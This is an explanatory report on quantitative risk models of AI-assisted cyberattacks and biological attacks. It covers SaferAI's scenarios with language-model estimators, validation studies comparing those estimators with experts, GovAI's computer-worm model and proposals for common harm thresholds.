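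Finally, the researchers would need a result to compare the estimates with. Yearly damage is hard to measure and even harder to attribute to AI. Uplift studies are a more practical test, and SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before some of them begin. For example, one group of experts could predict how many novices would complete a simulated attack with an AI model's help, while another group estimated the success rate at each stage and multiplied the results. This would show which method better predicts success in an attack. It couldn't test Roger's point about feedback, because higher profits don't attract more criminals to a simulation and companies don't respond to simulated losses.

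## Can language models stand in for the experts?

SaferAI needed estimates for nine scenarios but had a human panel for only one. Each expert on that panel gave 50 best guesses, or 200 numbers including the ranges and confidence levels. If the other scenarios needed about as many, each expert would have to give about 1,800 numbers, and a panel of nine experts would give about 16,000. The experts would also have to revise many of these whenever the researchers changed a benchmark or a baseline.

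The nuclear industry has accepted this kind of expense. Lorenz and Fritz cite a US study of accident risk at five nuclear plants that occupied several hundred experts for years.

SaferAI's LLM estimators, the language models it used in place of experts, are much cheaper and faster than a human panel. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with language models, each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. SaferAI's human panel took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

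### How SaferAI prompted its estimators

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hoping to get a wider variety of opinions, the researchers wrote five "personas", each describing a security expert with a different background. Lorenz and Fritz later adapted the set, and their version includes a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

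Each prompt contained a persona, the baseline figures for one risk factor, and instructions to break a benchmark task into the steps needed to solve it and judge how hard they were. The model then reasoned about how an AI with those abilities could help an attacker, made a first estimate, considered what the estimate's range implied, and gave a final answer.

The personas didn't discuss their answers. The researchers used only one round of estimates because, in early trials, a second round hadn't noticeably improved them. A cybersecurity expert then read all the estimates of AI's effect, looking for implausible ones. A review like this can catch a strange number, but it is less likely to catch a bias that makes hundreds of numbers somewhat too low, because each would look reasonable alone.

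### The comparison with nine experts

The researchers could compare the language model's estimates with human ones only in the ransomware scenario. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%.

Errors in the quantities affect the total more. An estimator that set the success probability of each of the five attack steps 6% too low would underestimate the overall success rate by about 27%. One that set just two of the quantities 70% too low would underestimate yearly harm by 91%. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger than the language model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

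Quarks and colleagues reported separately in 2025 that, in SaferAI's earlier experiments, LLM estimates were also closer to those of the more conservative human experts. The researchers acknowledge that all their totals may therefore be too low. The other eight scenarios have no human panel to compare the LLM estimates with.

The five personas also agreed with each other more than the nine experts did. This could mean that the evidence points clearly to one answer, or that the personas were too alike. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human experts became less certain and gave more weight to extreme outcomes. The language model showed no such pattern.

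Ranges that are too narrow can also lower the average. In some of the other scenarios, the researchers gave the language model a lopsided baseline range and got back a narrower, more symmetrical one. Under the PERT formula, for example, a baseline of 10 gangs with a range of 1 to 50 has a mean of about 15. An estimate that reflects a small boost from AI might be 11 gangs, with a range of 8 to 14. The best guess has risen from 10 to 11, but the mean has fallen from about 15 to 11, so the risk model would show AI reducing the number of gangs. This effect helps explain why a few of SaferAI's scenarios show less harm with AI than without it.

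The language model also sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder benchmark task than for an easier one. The prompt described a hypothetical AI that could solve every task up to and including the given one, so a harder task only added to its abilities and should never have made it less useful to a criminal. The researchers suggest that the model may have been reacting to how relevant each task was, or that their difficulty ranking was wrong, but neither explanation would make the answers consistent. The human experts avoided this mistake overall, perhaps because they saw all the tasks together and felt they ought to raise their estimates each time.

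### Predicting benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested LLM estimators more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*. Their work isn't fully independent of SaferAI's, because Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI cyber report. The results below come from the revised version of the paper and differ from those in the first version.

Their method follows a human Delphi study more closely than SaferAI's did. Five personas answer separately, another language model summarises the answers without attributing them to anyone, and the personas answer again.

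No one knows how many gangs would use a given AI model, so Lorenz and Fritz began with quantities they could check. They took the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel to predict it from the others in a single round. The benchmarks were Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws.

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Guessing the average of the other scores |
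|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, typical error | 5.7 points | 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench, typical error | 4.5 points | 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym, typical error | 5.6 points | 4.9 points | 16.7 points |
| Correlation with true scores | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.93 to 0.98 | |

A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions and true scores fell exactly on an upward-sloping line, so these results are very good. Two of the three open-weight models that Lorenz and Fritz tested did about as well. The third, Llama 4 Maverick, had an error of 10.8 points on Cybench.

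The models might have remembered the Cybench scores, some of which were online before their training ended. To check, Lorenz and Fritz asked them to recall each score without seeing the others. The errors rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, so memory alone can't explain the results.

The models were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Each persona gave a plausible range with its prediction, but these ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals. However, a risk model's simulation turns every range into a probability distribution, which requires an assumption about how often the range contains the true value. If that assumption were 90% for a range that contains it only 39% of the time, the resulting range for yearly harm would be far too narrow.

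### Responding to evidence

A good estimator should do better when it has more relevant information. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the predictions with the names of the agents and benchmarks removed. On Cybench, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22, and on CyberGym from 0.92 to −0.40. (Guessing near the average produces a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers the average of those that remain.)

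Almost all of the improvement came from restoring the agents' names, while describing the benchmark made little difference. One persona explained its prediction by reasoning that GPT-4o was weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but stronger than o3-mini. The models did well here largely because of their extensive prior knowledge of other AI models, which is much less useful for estimating how criminals behave.

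The estimates should also move by the right amount, which is harder to test. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 to repeat a study in which experts had estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. They then gave the model a few years of newer observations, which barely departed from the earlier trend. The model cut its estimate for the year 2300 under high warming from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of this cut was justified, and it seems large for so few years of data.

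### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated both of SaferAI's human studies. In the pilot, the two groups of experts had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 was only 5.0 points from group A, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from group B. Unless group A was right, GPT-5.1's closeness to it is little evidence of accuracy. Opus 4.1 gave even higher estimates and was 12.8 points from group A.

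In the ransomware study, both models' estimates were close to the human panel's for most of the probabilities, but not for the counts. The table shows the estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest selected tasks, with SaferAI's own LLM estimates for comparison. The last column is the product of the first two.

| | Gangs | Attempts per gang per year | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
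| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (SaferAI) | 17.7 | 250 | 4,400 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,400 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 158,000 |

SaferAI had found its estimators to be more cautious than people, but Opus 4.1 estimated 13 times as many attacks as the human panel. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model, so a modeller can't correct for it by scaling up every language model's estimates.

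The written reasons don't explain the gap. Both GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 listed the same limits on the growth of ransomware, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. Their answers differed on what it would mean for an AI to solve the hardest tasks. GPT-5.1 described a capable assistant for writing exploits, while Opus 4.1 predicted that the technical side of hacking would become accessible to many more people. The two human groups in the pilot disagreed in a similar way, and a better benchmark score wouldn't settle either disagreement.

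### The ransom question

The largest error that Lorenz and Fritz traced came from the ambiguous ransom worksheet. The human panel correctly started from the average payment of $550,000, but in each of the two language-model panels, four of the five personas multiplied that figure by the 30% chance of payment and started from $165,000.

Discussion made this worse for Opus 4.1. The one persona that had started from $550,000 answered $575,000 in the first round, then lowered its answer to $275,000 after the summary showed it was an outlier. Its GPT-5.1 counterpart kept its answer, on the grounds that the others had probably confused the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

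Lorenz and Fritz rewrote the question to make clear that it covered only victims who pay, and asked it again. Every persona's estimate now started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median at all five levels of AI capability, while Opus 4.1 rose to 1.7 times the human figure at the highest level.

This shows one advantage of LLM estimators, since reconvening nine experts to fix the wording of a question would cost far more. But the researchers investigated because the LLM estimates differed from a human panel's. In a scenario without a panel, they could easily have missed an estimate that was 70% too low. Reading the explanations might not have helped, because Opus 4.1's written reasons mentioned only modest improvements in the attackers' methods. The $165,000 appeared only in its reasoning traces, the working that a model produces before it answers.

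### Five personas and one model

Personas are supposed to replace the variety of a human panel. Lorenz and Fritz measured how well they do this in the ransomware study by comparing the differences between personas on the same model with the differences between GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 when given the same persona.

| | First round | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
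| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

The choice of model affected the estimates twice as much as the persona did before discussion, and almost nine times as much afterward. In a separate check on the pilot study, replacing the five security experts with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

Five personas on one model are closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five. If the errors of five estimators have a correlation of 0.8, for example, averaging their estimates reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent estimates would. Discussion among the personas then removes most of their small differences, which makes the panel look more certain without adding any information.

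Lorenz and Fritz advise analysts to judge uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by the disagreement between models. SaferAI's eight LLM-only scenarios each rely on the same single model, so they can't be used to measure disagreement between models. The table of attacks above suggests that this disagreement would have been considerable.

### What the tests can establish

Predicting benchmark scores is much easier than estimating the quantities in a risk model, the task it stands in for. A panel predicting one agent's Cybench score can see 19 other scores on the same test, but nobody has 19 observations of how many gangs take up ransomware at different levels of AI capability. On CyberGym, the panels' predictions were furthest off when the hidden agent had outperformed all the agents they could see. This matters because risk models are most useful for AI that is better than anything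 observed so far.

GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were about equally good at predicting benchmark scores, yet one estimated 27 gangs and the other 175. Their results on that test don't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

Lorenz and Fritz accept that their tests don't prove the estimates are accurate. They treat accuracy on known quantities and sensitivity to evidence as necessary conditions, so failing either would disqualify an estimator. They count agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence, because the experts can be wrong too. Lorenz and Fritz point out that nobody can check a human panel's answers to these questions either.

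This is reasonable, but a necessary condition is useful only if it excludes many bad estimators. The tests would exclude a model that ignored its evidence or guessed near the average, but a model whose estimate of attack volume was wrong by a factor of ten still passed, and that model may be either GPT-5.1 or Opus 4.1.

Social scientists have a similar debate about using language models in place of survey respondents. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) find little consensus on how to show that such surrogates are valid. They class one common strategy, "validate-then-simulate", as heuristic. Researchers check simulated answers against some human ones and then rely on the simulation elsewhere. SaferAI did much the same when it compared its estimators with people on one scenario and used them for eight more. SaferAI's problem is harder in one way, because a simulated survey only has to match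 what people would answer, whereas a simulated expert can match real experts perfectly and still be wrong about crime.

### Evidence from forecasting contests

SaferAI's case for LLM estimators also relied on research showing that language models can forecast real events. That evidence has become much stronger since 2025. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions. In its head-to-head scoring, zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

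| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gaps in both 2026 seasons are small enough to be due to chance. Wilson (2026) reports this for the summer in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The best professionals still have an edge. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

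In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, changed his mind in August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he also discloses that he works with an AI forecasting company.

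These results weaken the argument that language models can't reason well about uncertain events. SaferAI had said that LLM estimators would only need to match human forecasters to be useful, because they are much faster and cheaper. The best systems now roughly match them. In the spring, the Metaculus bots came out slightly ahead on numerical questions, the kind on which SaferAI's estimators differed most from people, though there were only 21 such questions.

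But the contests test a different skill in two respects. The leading bots search the news and often combine several models, while SaferAI's estimators were one model following a fixed series of prompts. The contest questions also have answers within months. A typical one asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, which has a definite answer and years of past figures to draw on. Lorenz and Fritz draw the same distinction. Forecasters can eventually compare a prediction with what happened, but a gang's chance of success with a hypothetical AI is a rate under stated assumptions, and one attack's success or failure is compatible with almost any rate.

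Adding models to a panel helps only if they are good ones. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the top ten. An analyst who wants several models' opinions should therefore first test each one on questions with known answers.

For now, the evidence supports dividing the work between language models and human experts. In the ransomware scenario, six of the ten factors were probabilities, on which language models and people mostly agreed. The other four were the number of gangs, the number of attempts, the ransom and the recovery cost. If human experts estimated only those four, each would give 20 best guesses per scenario instead of 50. Several language models could estimate the six probabilities, and the experts could look at any the models disagreed on.

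## What have the first risk models estimated?

SaferAI used its language-model estimators to calculate yearly harm in all nine of its cyber scenarios. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares three levels of AI: none, the best available in October 2025, and an AI that saturates both Cybench and BountyBench. The October 2025 AI raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. The AI that saturates the benchmarks raised the estimates further.

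Other researchers have started from different indicators, including the share of hackers who can write a powerful exploit and how much AI reduces the cost of an attack.

### What counted as late-2025 AI

SaferAI had to improvise to find the hardest BountyBench task that existing AI models could solve. The researchers had ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. In the best result that they knew of, an OpenAI coding agent running o3 found five of the benchmark's vulnerabilities, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would take the total past 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14.

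It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The estimators were therefore judging an AI that was more reliable on easy tasks than the real one but could not solve any hard ones. The researchers point out two other errors with opposite effects. Giving the agent three tries at each task made it look more capable, while the lack of newer models on the benchmark's leaderboard made the state of the art look weaker.

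### Results across the scenarios

The estimators expected AI to help amateur phishers because it could already write personalised emails and gather information about targets. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests those skills, so the largest increase came in a scenario where the indicators are least relevant. That increase probably reflects the language model's general knowledge of AI more than the benchmark scores.

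AI didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. For sabotage of a multi-state electricity company, the estimators thought late-2025 AI couldn't yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to saturate the benchmarks probably could. If they are right, the risk in this scenario could stay almost flat at first as benchmark scores climb, and then increase quickly.

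The report measures AI's effect on attacks with two ratios. "Efficacy uplift" is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the chance without it, and "volume uplift" is the same ratio for the number of attacks per year. In the model, late-2025 AI raised the chance of success in every scenario except state espionage and data theft using purchased passwords. The data theft scenario still had one of the two largest increases in volume, alongside phishing, which means more attempts, each no more likely to succeed.

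The paired scenarios did not clearly show whether AI helps attackers take on larger victims. In the ransomware scenarios, more gangs attacked small businesses as AI improved, but the number attacking large businesses barely changed. In the electricity scenarios, AI that saturated the benchmarks drew relatively more attackers to the large company, but successful attacks rose less there than at the small one.

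The report gives detailed dollar figures for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller businesses:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most common total | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-2025 AI | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| AI that saturates both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Multiplying the most likely values gives $246 million for late-2025 AI, or 2.4 times the $104 million baseline, which was calculated the same way. The table's $103 million comes from the simulation, which gives lower totals, so its closeness to the baseline does not mean that AI had no effect. For its comparisons, SaferAI divides the average simulated harm with AI by the average without it.

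### Why two of the estimates fell

Estimated harm from state espionage and from ransomware against large businesses was lower with late-2025 AI than with no AI. The estimators' written reasons partly explain this, as they describe AI tools as a source of friction that could mislead attackers. This lowered the expected ransom in the ransomware scenario and all four factors in the espionage scenario. Because the factors are multiplied together, a 10% fall in each of the four would reduce yearly harm by 34%.

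The other cause, described in the previous section, is that the language model often narrowed lopsided baseline ranges, which lowered the average. The researchers think the two causes worked together. The same causes lowered individual factors in three other scenarios, but other factors rose enough to increase the total.

A new tool could plausibly hinder attackers at first, but they can stop using one that makes them worse. The estimators acknowledged that a top state unit would probably be skilled enough to limit the problem. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes espionage or ransomware less harmful.

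The narrowing also makes the seven increases hard to compare. It lowers the average more in a scenario with a very lopsided baseline than in one with a symmetrical baseline, so the lopsided scenario shows less uplift even if AI helps the attackers equally. For quantities such as the number of gangs, SaferAI could avoid this by asking for a percentage change and applying it to the whole baseline distribution. A 10% increase would then raise the average by 10%, whatever the distribution's shape.

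### Which factors drive the increase

When several factors change at once, how much of the increase in harm is attributed to each can depend on the order in which they are counted. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks and triples the damage from each, so that yearly harm rises from $100 million to $600 million. If the extra attacks are counted first, they account for $100 million of the increase and the extra damage per attack accounts for $400 million. If the extra damage per attack is counted first, it accounts for $200 million and the extra attacks account for $300 million.

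A Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of the factors. In this example, the Shapley values are $200 million for the number of attacks and $300 million for the damage per attack.

SaferAI applies the method to the logarithm of harm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the logarithm of its own multiplier, and the order no longer matters. The number of attacks doubles, which contributes about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and the damage triples, which contributes about 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), so the number of attacks gets 39% of the credit and the damage gets 61%.

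The table applies this calculation to the most likely values for ransomware against smaller businesses. SaferAI uses averages instead, so its own shares differ.

| Factor | Multiplier, late-2025 AI | Share of increase | Multiplier, saturated benchmarks | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1.20 | 21% | 1.77 | 34% |
| Attempts per gang | 1.08 | 8% | 1.25 | 13% |
| Chance of success | 1.63 | 57% | 2.07 | 44% |
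| Damage per success | 1.12 | 13% | 1.16 | 9% |
| **Yearly harm** | **2.4** | | **5.3** | |

Late-2025 AI mostly makes existing gangs more successful. As AI improves further, the arrival of new gangs accounts for more of the increase.

No single factor dominates across the nine scenarios. The factor that matters most in one may hardly matter in another, or may even reduce the harm. The clearest pattern is that the number of attempts per actor never contributes the most. The estimators reasoned that attackers who strike more often need more infrastructure and are more likely to be caught.

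SaferAI scales the contributions so that their absolute values add up to 100% in every scenario. A scenario in which harm rises by 5% therefore looks as important as one in which it rises fivefold, and the shares mean little without the total change in harm for each scenario.

The researchers also estimated how much each step of an attack contributed to the higher chance of success. Initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact had the most influence. In the model of ransomware against smaller businesses, the researchers estimated an effect of AI only for these five steps, so at least in that scenario, the finding follows from the model's design.

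### How far to trust the numbers

The researchers call their results illustrative and warn against reading them as a forecast. They recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, partly because using language models as estimators is still experimental. But they think the results can help with relative judgments, such as which risks to address first.

Comparing estimates is more reasonable within a scenario than between scenarios. Estimates for the steps of a ransomware attack share a baseline and a set of assumptions, so they can be compared to see which step AI helps most. Ranking phishing against sabotage means comparing baselines that differ in quality and shape, and the method didn't reliably get even the direction of AI's effect right.

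The ransomware range also shows why the exact numbers are of little use to a company with a risk tolerance. For late-2025 AI, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th. A company with a limit of $100 million a year for this scenario couldn't tell from the model whether the harm was a tenth of that limit or 17 times it. Better data on one factor wouldn't fix this, because all four contribute similar amounts of uncertainty.

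### Computer worms

GovAI's 2026 report *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models attacks in which malware spreads by itself between computers and destroys or encrypts their data. Two such worms released in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, were plausibly the most damaging cyberattacks ever. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and they think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion. An accidental kill switch limited WannaCry's damage by stopping it after seven hours.

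Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and both attacks followed within two months. From this and other evidence, Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle to building such a worm is the "elite exploit", which spreads without any action by the victim, lets the attacker run programs remotely with high privileges, and works on widely used software. The other tasks are much easier, often by a factor of ten or more.

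The leak is unusually good evidence for a risk model because it shows what happened when the obstacle suddenly disappeared. It is weaker evidence about lone hackers, because states have carried out the recent major attacks even though anyone could obtain the leaked exploits.

The indicator in this model is the result of a hypothetical study in which access to frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. This result has a clear advantage over a benchmark score because it measures people doing the task that matters, so nobody has to guess how closely hacking puzzles resemble it. But a developer would need a group of skilled hackers and three months to run the study properly, and AI models now improve a lot in that time.

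### The worm calculation

The model divides attackers into five classes by skill. For each class, it multiplies two probabilities: that the class is capable of launching a worm, and that at least one of its members would be willing to. If the results for the five classes are *p*₁ to *p*₅, then:

chance of an attack in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

Multiplying this chance by the damage from an attack gives the expected harm. For example, if one class had a 10% chance of attacking, another had a 20% chance and the rest had none, the chance of an attack would be 28%. At $10 billion per attack, the expected harm would be $2.8 billion a year.

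The calculation covers only the first major attack. After that, companies might improve their defences or other attackers might copy the idea, but the researchers found these effects too hard to model.

The number of attackers affects the model's estimates only through willingness, since a larger class is more likely to have a willing member. Halstead and Righetti write that a separate factor might have been better. The model also assumes that everyone in a class is equally capable, which could make its estimates too low. If ten hackers are willing to release a worm, and AI gives each an independent 25% chance of being able to build one, the chance that at least one can is 94%. A model that treats the ten as a single block would estimate 25%.

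The researchers estimated the probabilities by combining their own judgment with a survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. Of the 33 people they invited, 17 to 21 answered in each of two waves. Respondents read a 16-page version of the report that left out the researchers' own estimates. The researchers set the damage from an attack themselves, at between $1 billion and $150 billion.

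Under the risk model, the exploit capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first attack. Survey respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. The table gives their median answers for 2026, with the baseline probabilities calculated from the reported increases.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion, no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
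| The same, if AI provides the exploit capability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI provides the exploit capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The probabilities fit the risk model fairly well. Halstead and Righetti convert the baseline probabilities into expected damage of $2.4 billion a year using the experts' answers and about $1 billion using the superforecasters'. If damage rises in line with the probabilities, the exploit capability adds about $6 billion by the experts' answers and $2 billion by the superforecasters', both within the model's range. This agreement is only weak support for either method because the answers came from the same small survey and the researchers chose the damage ranges used in both calculations.

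Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline totals for all worms implausible because they are about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. Very large but unlikely losses may explain much of the gap. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year, which alone adds about $1 billion to $10 billion to expected harm. The historical record since 2009 is too short to show whether a yearly risk of roughly one in a thousand is realistic.

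The answer to the question about a $10 billion attack is an exceedance probability, which SaferAI's models don't provide. It can be compared with the fictional tolerance in the framework by Campos and colleagues, which allowed a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. The experts put the chance of a loss 20 times that size at about 12% even without further AI progress. A developer could therefore meet such a limit only if the limit applied just to the risk that AI adds.

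### Conditions behind the worm estimates

Halstead and Righetti assume by default that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards. Their risk model also includes no benefit to defenders from AI.

Survey respondents also estimated how two other release policies would change the risk. Under one, developers keep the model private and train it to refuse requests for exploits. Under the other, selected defenders get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The median respondent for each policy thought it would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They expected refusals to stop mainly less skilled attackers, and several doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders to fix their software.

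The median expert expected AI to reach the exploit capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was far better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now say the forecasts appear conservative. They haven't studied Mythos in depth, but find it difficult to rule out that a freely downloadable model of that level, without safeguards, would meet their 25% condition.

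### The cost of an attack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also focuses on bottlenecks, but its indicator is how much AI reduces the cost of getting past them. According to SaferAI's cyber report, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, drawing on incident data from Google's threat intelligence teams. SaferAI used their attack categories as a starting point for its own scenarios, and suggests that future risk models could use similarly privileged data.

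An invented example shows why the bottleneck matters. An attack costs a gang $100,000, including $60,000 to develop an exploit and $5,000 to write emails. An AI that cuts the cost of the emails by 90% saves the gang $4,500, while one that cuts the cost of the exploit by 90% saves $54,000. A benchmark that weighted both tasks equally would give the two AIs the same score.

Measuring the time and other resources experts need also captures benefits that success rates don't measure. An AI may let experts succeed in a day instead of a month, even if it doesn't help them succeed more often.

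However, comparing a cost saving with a risk tolerance requires estimates of how attackers would respond to the saving and how much damage each attack would do. If the cost of an attack fell by half, a gang might attack twice as often, or at the same rate and keep the savings. SaferAI's estimators leaned towards the second view when they gave little weight to the number of attempts.

### From expected harm to a common threshold

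Anterola and colleagues want to derive a minimum cyber threshold that would apply to every developer. They translate companies' existing thresholds into added harm per year and find that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold correspond to roughly the same harm, so a common minimum looks feasible at that level. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

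Even where the harm is similar, OpenAI's threshold depends on what the AI model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would result. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

The calculation resembles SaferAI's, but it combines the number of attackers and their attempts into a single volume of attacks. AI increases this volume and, for some types of attack, the chance of success. Damage per successful attack stays fixed, which matters little if the ransomware figures above are typical, since damage accounted for only about a tenth of the increase there.

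For evidence of capability, the modelers use tests in which AI agents try to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. These tests are closer to a real attack than separate puzzles are, because an agent has to carry its progress from one step to the next. But the modelers acknowledge that the tests don't directly measure how often criminals would succeed.

The risk model then multiplies the harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases its AI. The number is 1 for public access through the developer's own service and lower for restricted access. It can be higher for open weights, because users can copy the AI model and remove its safeguards.

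Suppose an AI model would add $2 billion of harm a year through public access. A multiplier of 0.3 for vetted customers would reduce that to $0.6 billion, while a multiplier of 1.5 for open weights would raise it to $3 billion. Only the release to vetted customers would be acceptable under the benchmark of $1 billion a year.

This makes the threshold more useful to developers, who can change how they release a model more easily than they can change its knowledge. But the evidence is weakest for the release multipliers. Anterola and colleagues describe all their success probabilities, attack volumes and multipliers as their own illustrative assumptions, which expert estimates and audited data should eventually replace.

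Tracking total losses also wouldn't show whether such a threshold had been crossed. An extra $1 billion would be only 0.2% of the assumed baseline of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, and the uncertainty in that baseline is hundreds of times larger than the extra $1 billion.

### Estimates for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons, so they listed the missing evidence. Two other studies have nevertheless linked AI capabilities to biological risk.

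Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the worm report, built a model of bioterrorism for GovAI in 2025. Its indicator is a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of STEM undergraduates able to do the relevant work. Like the worm indicator, it describes what people can do with AI's help, so a controlled study could in principle safely measure a proxy for it.

An indicator of this kind doesn't measure how many capable people would attempt an attack. In an imaginary country with 2 million STEM graduates, a 10-point rise would add 200,000 capable people. If one in 10 million of them made an attempt each year, there would be an average of one extra attempt every 50 years, compared with one every five years if the rate were one in a million. Capability tests can't measure this rate, and there are few past cases from which to estimate it.

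For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the overall risk, which avoids separate estimates of this kind. The respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change it. The experts predicted that the risk would rise substantially if language models achieved certain results on performance tests.

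Here the indicator is the test result, and the question specifies the severity. Respondents make their own assumptions about the number of attackers, their skill and their chance of success. The resulting estimates can be compared directly with a limit on the yearly probability of such an epidemic, but they don't show which assumptions most affect the risk.

### Where the inputs come from

The three cyber models that estimate harm rely on different mixtures of data and judgment:

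| Model | Measured or based on records | Estimated by a panel | Assumed by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's nine scenarios | Benchmark scores and parts of the crime baseline | AI's effect on each factor, using language models and, for one scenario, human experts | Attackers have full access to AI; defenders don't respond |
| GovAI's worm model | The history of past worms | Attackers' capability and willingness | Damage per attack; AI doesn't help defenders |
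| Anterola and colleagues | Surveys of cybercrime losses and tests on a simulated network | Nothing | Attack volumes, success probabilities and release multipliers |

None of the three has measured how its indicator changes the behaviour or success of real attackers. SaferAI would have to find out how much more often gangs succeed when they use an AI with a higher benchmark score. GovAI's indicator would require less guesswork about success, because the study GovAI describes would measure whether hackers can write the exploits. Researchers would still have to judge how many of those hackers would release a worm and how much damage it would do.

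## Can many evaluation results be combined into one indicator?

Developers may run dozens of evaluations on a new AI model, but a threshold is easiest to apply to a single number. Any method of combining the results loses some information, and the lost information can be what matters most for safety. Ziosi and colleagues list integrating capability assessments into risk models as an open problem.

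### The hardest task solved

SaferAI's models reduce an AI's results on a benchmark to the hardest task it can reliably solve. This works only if the tasks are ranked by difficulty. For Cybench, the researchers used first-solve time, the time the fastest human team took. BountyBench has no equivalent measure, and the size of the reward for each bug didn't always match its difficulty.

According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the researchers instead had a language model rank the BountyBench tasks in four ways:

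- giving each task a difficulty score
- estimating how long each task would take a human
- repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task
- repeatedly picking the hardest remaining task

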